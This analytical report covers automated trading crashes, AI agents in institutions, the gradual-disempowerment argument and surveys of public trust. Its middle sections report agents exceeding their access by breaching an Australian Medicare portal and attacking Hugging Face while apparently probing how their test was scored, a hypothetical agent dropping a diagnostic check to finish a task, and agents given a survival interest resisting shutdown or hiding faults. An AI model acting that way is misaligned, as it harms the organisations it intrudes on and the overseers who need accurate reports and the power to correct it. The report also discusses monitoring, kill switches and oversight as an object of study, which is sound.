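The events in China look like a magnet effect, but they could have other causes. A head of sales trading told Bloomberg that investors "rushed to the door" during the first stage because they feared a further fall. The final drop was also faster on 7 January, when investors had seen what happened on the 4th. However, sell orders pile up during any halt, and they would push the price down on reopening even if there were no risk of the market closing. Both days had also begun with heavy selling, which might have continued without the breaker. Chinese shares fell further later that month, when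 the breaker was no longer in use.

Intraday data have not settled whether the thresholds had a magnet effect. At least one analysis of the Chinese data found none, contrary to what many critics had assumed. Researchers have only two days of closures to study, and they cannot observe how investors would have behaved on those days without a threshold. The regulator's own verdict is also weak evidence, since it was explaining a decision to withdraw an unpopular rule. Spacing thresholds widely makes sense either way, because it has few drawbacks and removes one reason to panic.

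### Investors' trust after the crash

The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points on 6 May and closed 348 points down. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) described this as "rattling U.S. investor confidence", but offered no measurement of confidence. Confidence was already low because the 2008 banking crisis had cost many households a large part of their savings, and in May 2010 investors were also worried about government debt in Europe. A poll that found little trust in the share market that summer could have reflected any of these.

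The two crises also gave people different reasons for distrust. In 2008 they learned that banks had taken risks they could not cover. The Flash Crash raised doubts about whether the market would carry out an ordinary order at a fair price. Researchers could isolate the crash's effect on trust by comparing investors who held the 300 or so worst-hit shares and funds with similar investors who did not, since both groups had lived through 2008 and read the same news from Europe.

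Some loss of trust was justified. An investor whose stop order sold a sound share for a fraction of its value learned that such orders can execute at almost any price. It would be sensible to set a minimum price on future stop orders, but giving up on shares altogether because of 20 bad minutes would probably be an overreaction.

### Trading by AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules, but regulators now worry about AI agents that devise and carry out their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI could lead to correlated behaviour, with many firms buying or selling together (GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*). A year later it told Parliament that it was testing for "herding" by AI agents, which could amplify a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's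 criticism that it was waiting to see what would happen.

Most trading desks do not yet face this danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, coding support and surveillance. Firms find it hard to predict what such systems will do, or to set reliable limits on them in fast-changing markets. The Bank thinks firms may rely on AI more directly if it starts to outperform older models in tests.

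Correlation between agents matters more than the quality of any one agent. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that decides to sell heavily on one day in ten. If the agents decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run on the same model and respond to the same news in the same way, they all sell on the same day, one day in ten. A firm that tests only its own agent can't distinguish these cases, because the test results would be the same in both.

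To study this, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said the work should help identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals, and of a circuit breaker or "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a collapse. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action.

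A simulation can compare designs under identical conditions, which nobody could do with the two days in China. But agents that know the rules might learn to sell just before a threshold, as people may have done there, so the simulation needs to include the halts.

On the day of the May 2010 crash, 16 high-frequency accounts did more than a quarter of E-mini trading. A kill switch that shut them all off during the crash would have removed their buy orders along with their sell orders, when the market was already short of buyers. The exchange's pause stopped trades for everyone but let buyers keep placing orders.

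## AI agents in institutions and the argument about slow loss of human influence

The trading programs in the Flash Crash could do little except place and cancel orders, and an exchange could pause them all at once. An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, an agent working on a research question for the American developer OpenAI reached non-public files on an Australian government website. The government learned of this from OpenAI in September.

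### The Medicare portal breach

The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Researchers use the portal for aggregated figures, and it is run by Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

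OpenAI discovered the breach because of another incident. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, taken without a person directing each one.

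OpenAI then searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar cases. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. The next table divides the time between the breach and the public announcement.

| Period | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
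| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days. It did not know about the breach for up to 54 of them, and better monitoring would have shortened that period. It knew for the other 29 but had not told the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

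The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* places a meeting between Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI therefore had a more direct route to the government than a public inbox.

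The government's own monitoring had not detected the breach. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, he said investigators would also examine why the monitoring had failed (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. The balancing loop that corrected the portal therefore depended on the developer's own review, which began only because a different victim had gone public.

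### From apology to proposed law

Kwon flew to Sydney for a 6 October hearing of parliament's joint committee on AI and began with an apology. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI knew it had "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The article also cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey dates from August, before the public knew of the breach, so it can't measure the breach's effect on trust.

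Kwon had better evidence that OpenAI's conduct had changed. He said the company now monitored training models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That is far better than the earlier 83 days. But this is the company's own account of one incident, which happened while Australian politicians and journalists were watching the company closely.

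The hearing provided most of what Bovens requires for accountability, since the company explained itself and a parliamentary forum questioned it, but consequences were harder to find. In September Albanese said OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*). By November HeadTopics reported that the company was not expected to face any. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

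On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the breach, but courts would have to decide what steps were reasonable in a field where practice changes every few months.

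Some headlines presented these plans as firmer than they were. The relevant recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese promised that national standards due by the end of the year would require notification. At the start of December, the government still planned to introduce dedicated legislation in 2027.

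The government did not release the full review, which Albanese attributed to national security. Marles said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that people should have great confidence in them. He may be right, but the public could not read the evidence he was relying on, and had just learned that an agency had missed a breach for almost three months. Withholding confidence until more of the review came out would be reasonable.

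### Making developers report

A penalty for breaches can discourage developers from reporting them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty for a breach is A$10 million and the government has a 5 per cent chance of discovering an unreported one. Concealing a breach then costs A$0.5 million on average, while reporting it costs A$10 million. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to cut the penalty for a promptly reported breach to less than A$0.5 million or raise the penalty for concealment above A$200 million. If the government could detect half of unreported breaches, a concealment penalty of just over A$20 million would be enough.

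Australia seems likely to combine these approaches, because according to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties. Unless the agencies get better at detection, that protection would have to be close to immunity. Moving data off old systems also helps. After the breach, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government platform (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

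Speed matters for the government too. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a weakness in software and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If so, an agency that checks its warnings once a day may read one after an attacker has used the weakness.

### Checks that depend on the developer

In the United States, the incidents led to several restraints on development, most of them voluntary. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the company announced a wider pause. It would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1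 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These were real losses. They also show that OpenAI could stop a product because of its internal tests, so the tests are more than publicity. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, and it also decides whether its safeguards are good enough to resume.

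| Check | Who began it | Who can end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The developer that admits them |
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Any company that signed |
| FTC investigation | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The commission or a court |
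| Australian regulator (planned) | Australian government | Parliament |

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Altman promised the same for its competitor OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

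The investigation by the FTC, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, is different because the commission can legally compel companies to produce documents. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. It may have little to do with the Hugging Face attack, since Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in that incident.

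Voluntary checks are weakest when following them would hurt a company most. A developer that pauses bears all the lost sales and time itself, and rivals that carry on gain customers. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, such as the users of a website its agents might have attacked. The accord could reduce this problem if all six companies kept to it, but a company that expects the others to break it has a reason to break it first.

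Embedded evaluators could still be valuable because they address the problem of detection. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a breach of an Australian government website. A committee can question that statement, but an evaluator with access to the transcripts could check whether it is true.

The evaluator would have to search the records for signs of intrusion. A random sample can show how often welfare software makes ordinary errors, but breaches are too rare to find that way. If there were 100 breaches in a billion runs, examining a million runs at random would give about a one in ten chance of finding any. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of the hearing. Few regulators could pay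 for such a search, so an evaluator would probably have to use the developer's computers as well as its records. This arrangement can work only if the developer cannot remove evaluators for what they find.

### Why sanctions do not discipline an agent

The Australian government called the Medicare agent "rogue", and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". DeBardeleben, writing about the Hugging Face case, argues that such language puts accountability in the wrong place. On the evidence available to him, the agent in that case had kept to its assigned objective after its containment failed. People who blame a disobedient machine will look for a more obedient one. They may not ask which human decisions gave a test any power over another company's systems.

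An agent has no job or standing to lose, so the threat of sanctions does not restrain it in advance as it does a person. Being able to predict consequences does not change this. In DeBardeleben's example, a laboratory asks an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation. Dropping a diagnostic check would let the simulation finish but hide the fault that scientists need to know about. The agent might predict this accurately and drop the check anyway, if its training and instructions reward finishing strongly enough. Better prediction could even make matters worse by helping the agent find shortcuts whose harms appear later.

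Developers might try to build agents that have something to lose, such as their continued operation. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but thinks it could backfire, because an agent with an interest in surviving would also have a reason to resist shutdown or conceal its faults. Human institutions have the same problem. Officials in the Robodebt and Horizon cases had careers and reputations to protect, and some hid what they knew.

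Retraining also has an advantage over punishment that DeBardeleben's comparison leaves out. Dismissing one dishonest clerk affects the others only if they hear about it and take it as a warning, but a developer that corrects a model can replace every copy. The correction may fail in situations nobody tested, and then every copy will share the fault. For faults that testers can reproduce, though, retraining may work better than deterrence does on people.

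The people who need this correction depend on the company to make it. Services Australia could repair its portal, but it could not retrain OpenAI's model or restrict the agent's internet access. It could influence the agent only through OpenAI, which at the time had no clear duty even to tell it what had happened. DeBardeleben suggests dividing the work so that the process proposing an action is never its only approver and auditor. The limits on an agent should become stricter as it gains the power to change more things and to make changes that are harder to undo.

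The Medicare case complicates that rule because the danger came from what the agent could access. Its task, collecting statistics, looks like harmless, read-only work, and a manager who ranked tasks by risk would probably have put it near the bottom. An institution therefore has to judge an agent's access as well as its task.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden risks, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an automated power grid, from slow, large-scale erosion within a society, such as growing political polarisation through social media. The Medicare breach was sudden, with a date, a victim and eventually a hearing, all of which a slow change would lack.

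Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over their own institutions without any AI system seizing power. Their first premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People steer institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because a state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers. If a government neglects its people too badly, they may stop paying taxes, working or obeying. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

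The next premise is that AI reduces institutions' need for people. If AI systems can do most work more cheaply, firms employ fewer people, and the state can collect its revenue from the firms that own the systems. Administration and policing also need fewer staff, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. Nobody has to intend this result, because a firm or government that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that does not.

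Open forms of influence, such as spending and voting, also weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and voters find it harder to judge a government whose work they no longer take part in or understand. Where institutions already reward harmful activities, such as selling addictive products, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

The final premise is that the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another's drift away from human influence. Firms that earn their income through AI lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to agree. If AI systems also produce most of the news, entertainment and conversation, people may come to see the arrangement as normal and press less for change. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the means to reverse the loss of influence.

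A small model with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on correction. Let x be how far each of the three has drifted from what people want, and suppose for simplicity that they drift equally. Each year brings new drift d, people correct a fraction c of the existing drift, and each of the three picks up a fraction k of the drift in each of the other two:

x(t+1) = (1 − c + 2k) x(t) + d

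If c is greater than 2k, the drift settles at d/(c − 2k). With k at 0.05, the results are:

| Share corrected each year (c) | Where the drift settles |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 times the yearly drift |
| 0.15 | 20 times |
| 0.12 | 50 times |
| 0.10 or less | Never |

The links between the three are the same in every row. Drift gets out of control because people gradually lose the ability to correct it, and the last small losses cause most of the damage. A society could therefore lose much of that ability and still look fairly stable. But the model supports the conclusion only if c falls to 2k, and nobody has measured either number.

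### Votes, property and the evidence from oil states

Critics can point out that people keep many rights without being economically useful. Retired people vote, collect pensions and own houses, and governments take care not to offend them. Laws and constitutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them.

The usual reply is that retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and who staff the courts and the offices that pay the pensions. If hardly anyone's work were needed, there would be no such group to enforce everyone else's rights. This answers the example well, but it does not prove that the rights would fail. Officials and judges might keep enforcing them out of conviction, and politicians would still need votes to keep their jobs.

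Property rights offer people less protection than votes. Suppose one household lives on A$80,000 in wages and A$1,000 in dividends, while another has A$100,000 in dividends. If AI eliminates wages and multiplies dividends by ten, the first household's income falls to A$10,000 and the second's rises to A$1 million, even though the law has fully protected the property of both. The first household would have to rely on its vote to get a share of the gains through taxes or public ownership.

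Countries that live on oil offer evidence about whether votes would be enough. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, as would the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Ross's result may partly reflect countries that were undemocratic before they found oil. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and remained one.

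These findings are evidence against the idea that a state stops serving people as soon as it no longer needs their taxes. They are weaker evidence against the whole argument, because oil states still need people to run hospitals, teach, police the streets and fight. Full automation would remove all of these needs together, and no historical case comes close to that.

Another objection is that people will still be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. People in those jobs could still refuse. But their influence would depend on whether they really controlled the AI. The accountants who forwarded reports unread still had jobs, and the Australian assessors who could not override the aged care algorithm still signed off on its results.

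AI could also strengthen people's ability to correct institutions. A claimant with a capable assistant might find the error in a benefits decision and write a good appeal in an afternoon. This is compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't require AI to be disobedient. Even if every agent faithfully serves its user, users competing with one another may together produce an outcome that few of them want. Darius and colleagues argue more generally that a system can behave badly even when each of its components behaves well. They support this with constructed scenarios, which can show how such a failure might happen but not how likely it is.

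### What the incidents say about the forecast

The events of 2026 are weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because people made the decisions that most affected the outcome. OpenAI's staff took 29 days to send an email, and Australian ministers decided what to publish. A prime minister could still complain directly to the company's chief executive, and a parliamentary committee could get a senior executive to cross the Pacific and apologise. According to Darius and colleagues, no software agent in late 2025 set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers.

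The Australian government had reasons to be careful with OpenAI, a company it wanted to regulate, and this part of the story does fit the argument. The government depended on OpenAI for its knowledge of the breach, and according to The Straits Times it was also keen to attract investment from American AI companies. But governments have long been in this position with banks and mining companies, which people own and manage. The case therefore shows the influence of a large firm, not yet a loss of influence by people in general.

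In their 2026 review, Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner separate established findings from proposed long-term consequences. They suggest that a machine's results can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine does not understand its role. The aged care algorithm is a clear case, because a rule made its result final. The claim that many such rules would add up to a permanent loss of human influence is still a forecast.

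Researchers could test parts of the argument before its prediction comes true or fails. They could follow public agencies as they automate and record how many staff can still change a decision, how long corrections take and how often complaints lead to a change in the rules. If agencies that needed fewer people also became slower to correct mistakes, after allowing for the quality of their software, the second premise would have some direct support. If they corrected mistakes as fast as before, votes and law would be doing more to keep agencies responsive than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

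## Surveys and experiments on automation and trust in institutions

Tracking agencies as they automate would show how well they correct mistakes, but not whether the public trusts them. People often make claims about trust without measuring it. For example, VU Amsterdam writes in *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration*, an introduction to a research project, that the childcare benefits scandal did "significant damage to public trust", but gives no figures.

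To measure the damage to trust, researchers need to know how much people trusted the institution before and after it adopted the software, and how much they would have trusted it otherwise. Experiments provide that comparison, but usually with imagined institutions. Surveys cover real ones, but many other things change between surveys.

### Imagining AI in a government office

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people from an online panel in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions, one each of how their country might check tax returns, approve welfare benefits and decide on bail. For each description, the researchers picked one of five versions at random:

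- **Staff:** officials or judges do the work.
- **AI with benefits:** AI does the work or makes the first assessment, which is faster and more consistent.
- **Dependency:** the AI has the same benefits, but officials have lost the skill to check it or manage without it.
- **Contestability:** the AI has the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge a wrong decision.
- **Assessability:** the AI has the same benefits, but even the officials don't know how it decides.

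After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also strengthened the feeling of having lost control. When the description listed all the benefits but added a problem, trust fell to about half a point below its level for human staff. About two thirds of the people who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

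Wuttke and colleagues see a risk of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices the drawbacks. Their results fit this idea, but the study compares responses to different texts at a single point in time and does not track how anyone's trust changes as a government automates.

The texts also differ in more than the use of AI. In the staff version of the welfare description, applicants wait four to six weeks and officials overlook documents, while neither happens in the AI version. People may have trusted the government more because the service was better, whoever provided it. The problem versions describe serious failures, such as a tax office that could not find the cause of its own errors. A human office that gave no reasons and blocked appeals might have lost just as much trust, but the experiment did not include one.

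The experiment also cannot show which problem matters most, because readers who learned of one problem evidently assumed others. In an earlier test with 301 other people, the contestability text raised agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 1.31 points, almost as much as the dependency text did (1.57).

The researchers describe the effects as robust in all three areas, but the welfare results are weaker. For welfare, the falls in trust for dependency (0.24 points) and contestability (0.20) could be due to chance, as could the increase in lost control from AI with benefits alone (0.23).

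The experiment shows that people's trust depends on more than speed and cost. Their lower trust was also reasonable, because the bail version of the contestability text describes courts that presume the software is correct and leave defendants to prove otherwise, much as English courts did with Horizon.

### Dutch marks before and after the scandal

Two yearly surveys ask Dutch people to rate how well public offices function, out of ten. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) covers the benefits office, and Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025) covers the tax authority. The table shows the average ratings given by benefit recipients and by private taxpayers.

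| Year | Benefits office | Tax authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.47 | 6.16 |
| 2017 | 6.51 | 6.35 |
| 2018 | 6.58 | 6.38 |
| 2019 | 6.64 | 6.60 |
| 2020 | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 6.08 |
| 2022 | 6.27 | 6.12 |
| 2023 | 6.05 | 5.92 |
| 2024 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| 2025 | 6.93 | 6.44 |

Recipients' rating of the benefits office rose until 2019, while the office was still demanding full repayment from parents over small mistakes. It fell in 2020 and 2021, after the office had adopted a proportional rule. Recipients could rate only what they knew about, and most had no reason to know how the office treated parents it suspected of fraud. In the 2025 survey, people receiving childcare benefit make up only a quarter of the weighted sample.

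The fall coincided with the parliamentary report of December 2020 and the cabinet's resignation a month later, but also with the pandemic. The tax authority, Belastingdienst, found that its image had been fairly constant from 2010 to 2019 before most scores fell in 2020 and 2021, which fits either cause. According to its *Fiscale Monitor 2022*, citizens' ratings of fair and respectful treatment fell in 2020 and had barely improved two years later. A scandal about unfairness would explain this better than a pandemic, though people who could not reach an official during lockdown may also have felt badly treated.

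The later recovery is hard to interpret because the benefits survey switched to a different panel of respondents in 2023. That year, the average rating of how acceptable it is to claim too much on purpose fell from 1.97 to 1.53 on a five-point scale, after staying between 1.68 and 1.97 for 13 years. The new panel probably answers differently, so comparing scores from before and after the switch is risky.

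The marks from 2023 to 2025 come from the same panel, and the share of recipients who gave the office a failing mark fell from 29 to 16 per cent. However, marks rose most in 2024, when the survey dropped the tax authority's name from its question and stopped calling the office "Belastingdienst-Toeslagen". Some recipients may have given higher marks because they disliked the new name less. The survey also covers only people who receive benefits, so it misses those who no longer claim because they distrust the office.

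Ratings of an institution's service can rise while trust in it falls. Private taxpayers gave the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) a higher mark for service in 2025 than in 2024, but their score on a separate set of questions about trust fell from 3.2 to 3.0 out of 5. Belastingdienst had changed some of the questions, but concluded that this did not explain the whole fall.

### Trust in Australia and in the Post Office

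The OECD's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions in Australia* compares two surveys of about 2,000 Australians each, from late 2021 and late 2023. The share with high or moderately high trust in the federal government rose from 38 to 46 per cent. Trust in the federal civil service rose by four points to 50 per cent. Over the same period, trust in national governments fell by an average of two points in the 18 countries with figures for both years.

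The Royal Commission published its findings on Robodebt between these two surveys, but the rise is a poor measure of the Commission's effect because so much else changed. Australians elected a new government in 2022, which the OECD thinks may have raised trust in several institutions, and different companies ran the two surveys. The Commission's report might have lowered trust by exposing the scheme, or raised it by showing that the state could investigate itself, and the election could have hidden either effect.

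Both surveys also came after the government had abandoned Robodebt, so they can't measure how much the scheme reduced trust while it was running. They are more useful as a starting point for studying two later events, the aged care algorithm and OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal.

A "before" date is hard to choose for a survey of trust in the British Post Office, because the public learned about Horizon's faults gradually, from the first magazine report in 2009 to the television drama in 2024. The survey would also have to ask separately about the branch and the company. Many customers know their local sub-postmaster, and they may trust that person more and the company less after learning how the company treated sub-postmasters.

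### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people notice bad news more easily than good, and that distrust sustains itself because people avoid the contact that might change their minds.

Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Political probity increases trust in government*, found the opposite pattern in the United States. In 2014 they gave people an article that described political corruption as rampant, one that argued it only seemed so, or one about two celebrities. They tested 643 people, then repeated the experiment with 1,324 others who were closer to the general population. The reassuring article raised trust in government by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The article about corruption had no detectable effect in either.

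To check whether any cheerful article would raise trust, the researchers wrote similar articles about American football. These did not change trust in government.

The result may be lopsided because trust had little room to fall. More than 80 per cent of people who read the celebrity article gave negative answers to all four questions on one of the trust scales, and about 30 per cent gave the lowest possible answers. But a statistical correction for this limit gave similar results. Martin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that news changes people's minds more when it contradicts what they already believe.

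A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a good report is three times as likely if officials are honest, and a bad report is three times as likely if they are dishonest. The table shows how a person who reasons consistently would revise their belief that officials are honest.

| Belief before the report | After a good report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
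| 80% | 92% | 57% |

Someone who starts with little trust gains 23 points from good news and loses 12 from bad news. Someone who starts with a lot of trust gains 12 and loses 23. Slovic's claim that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it may therefore be true of well-trusted institutions and false of distrusted ones, even if people give good and bad news equal weight.

In the British experiment, adding a problem to the AI description lowered trust by about one point, twice as much as describing the benefits had raised it. The good and bad passages weren't matched for strength, so this result may not support Slovic. A tax office completely dependent on its own software is more alarming than faster AI processing of tax refunds is reassuring.

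In the Netherlands, recipients' marks for the benefits office fell by 0.61 between 2019 and 2021, stayed low for two years, then rose by 0.88 between 2023 and 2025. Even allowing for changes to the survey, the recovery started late but was no slower than the fall. During such a delay, an institution could easily conclude that its repairs had failed and abandon them too early.

### Does one agency's failure spread to others?

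Different groups' ratings of the tax authority suggest that distrust spreads mainly among people who have little direct contact with an institution. The authority shared a name with the benefits office, but most taxpayers had nothing to do with childcare benefits.

| Group | Mark in 2019 | Mark in 2021 | No contact with the authority in the past year (2025 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private taxpayers | 6.60 | 6.08 | More than half |
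| Small and medium-sized firms | 6.77 | 6.50 | A third |
| Tax advisers | 6.51 | 6.62 | None |

The less contact a group had with the authority, the more its mark fell. People who rarely deal with the authority have to judge it largely by the news, while advisers can draw on their own recent dealings with it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pandemic could also have affected the three groups differently and the firms' marks had already begun to fall after 2018.

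Trust in most Australian institutions rose between 2021 and 2023. The OECD sees this as a sign that trust in one institution affects trust in others, though the 2022 federal election could have raised trust in all of them directly. Almost 90 per cent of people with high or low trust in the federal government had the same level of trust in their state government. The OECD suggests that some people may not know which government is responsible for what.

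Over a longer period, the share of Australians who thought people in government could be trusted fell from 43 per cent in 2007 to 30 per cent in 2022, according to Kumove's *Political crisis and social trust* (2024). Confidence in parliament and political parties also fell, but confidence in the police, the courts and the civil service rose slightly between the mid-2000s and 2018. Australians could evidently lose faith in politicians without losing faith in officials. The civil service figures end before the government admitted that Robodebt had no legal basis, so they don't show how people reacted when officials were at fault.

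### Does distrust of institutions make people distrust one another?

Kumove found that Australians who trusted political institutions were more likely to trust other people, but that trust among people did not fall when trust in politics did. In one survey, the share who said most people can be trusted was 46 per cent in 2005 and 49 per cent in 2018, and two other surveys also found almost no change. There are two main reasons to expect that losing trust in institutions would reduce trust among people. People may take officials' behaviour as a sign of how others behave, and they may trust strangers less if they doubt that courts and police will punish cheats.

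Kumove doubts that the loss of trust was too narrow to matter, even though Australians still had confidence in the police and courts. Greece, Finland and the United States lost trust in a wider range of institutions without losing trust among people. He prefers the explanation that people form their trust in others when young and change it little as adults. Upbringing could then explain why the same individuals tend to trust both institutions and strangers.

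If he is right, the damage could appear a generation later. Australians born in the 1990s, who grew up while political trust was falling, became less trusting of others during the 2010s, unlike older groups, though they later began to recover. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that failing institutions make adults distrust one another within a decade or so, but the question remains open for people who grow up with such institutions.

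### Whether distrust weakens correction

A fall in trust can affect an institution if it changes what people do. *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Parviainen, Koski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with four kinds of trust: policymakers' trust in automated systems and in citizens, and citizens' trust in automated systems and in policymakers. Officials who suspect citizens of cheating may introduce software to watch them, and its mistakes may then give citizens a reason to distrust the officials.

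The model is a theory, and the evidence for its links varies. The next table adds three ways citizens' distrust could affect an institution.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials distrust citizens → stricter automated checks | Internal documents from the Dutch scandal |
| Software fails → citizens trust government less | The British experiment with imagined failures, and Dutch marks that the pandemic may also have affected |
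| Citizens distrust government → they avoid its online services | Earlier studies that Parviainen and colleagues cite, which found this especially among people with low incomes |
| Citizens distrust government → they comply less or withhold information | Dutch tax surveys, which show a moderate correlation but no lasting fall in stated willingness to pay |
| Citizens distrust government → they stop complaining | Individual histories, such as convicted sub-postmasters who wanted nothing more to do with the courts |

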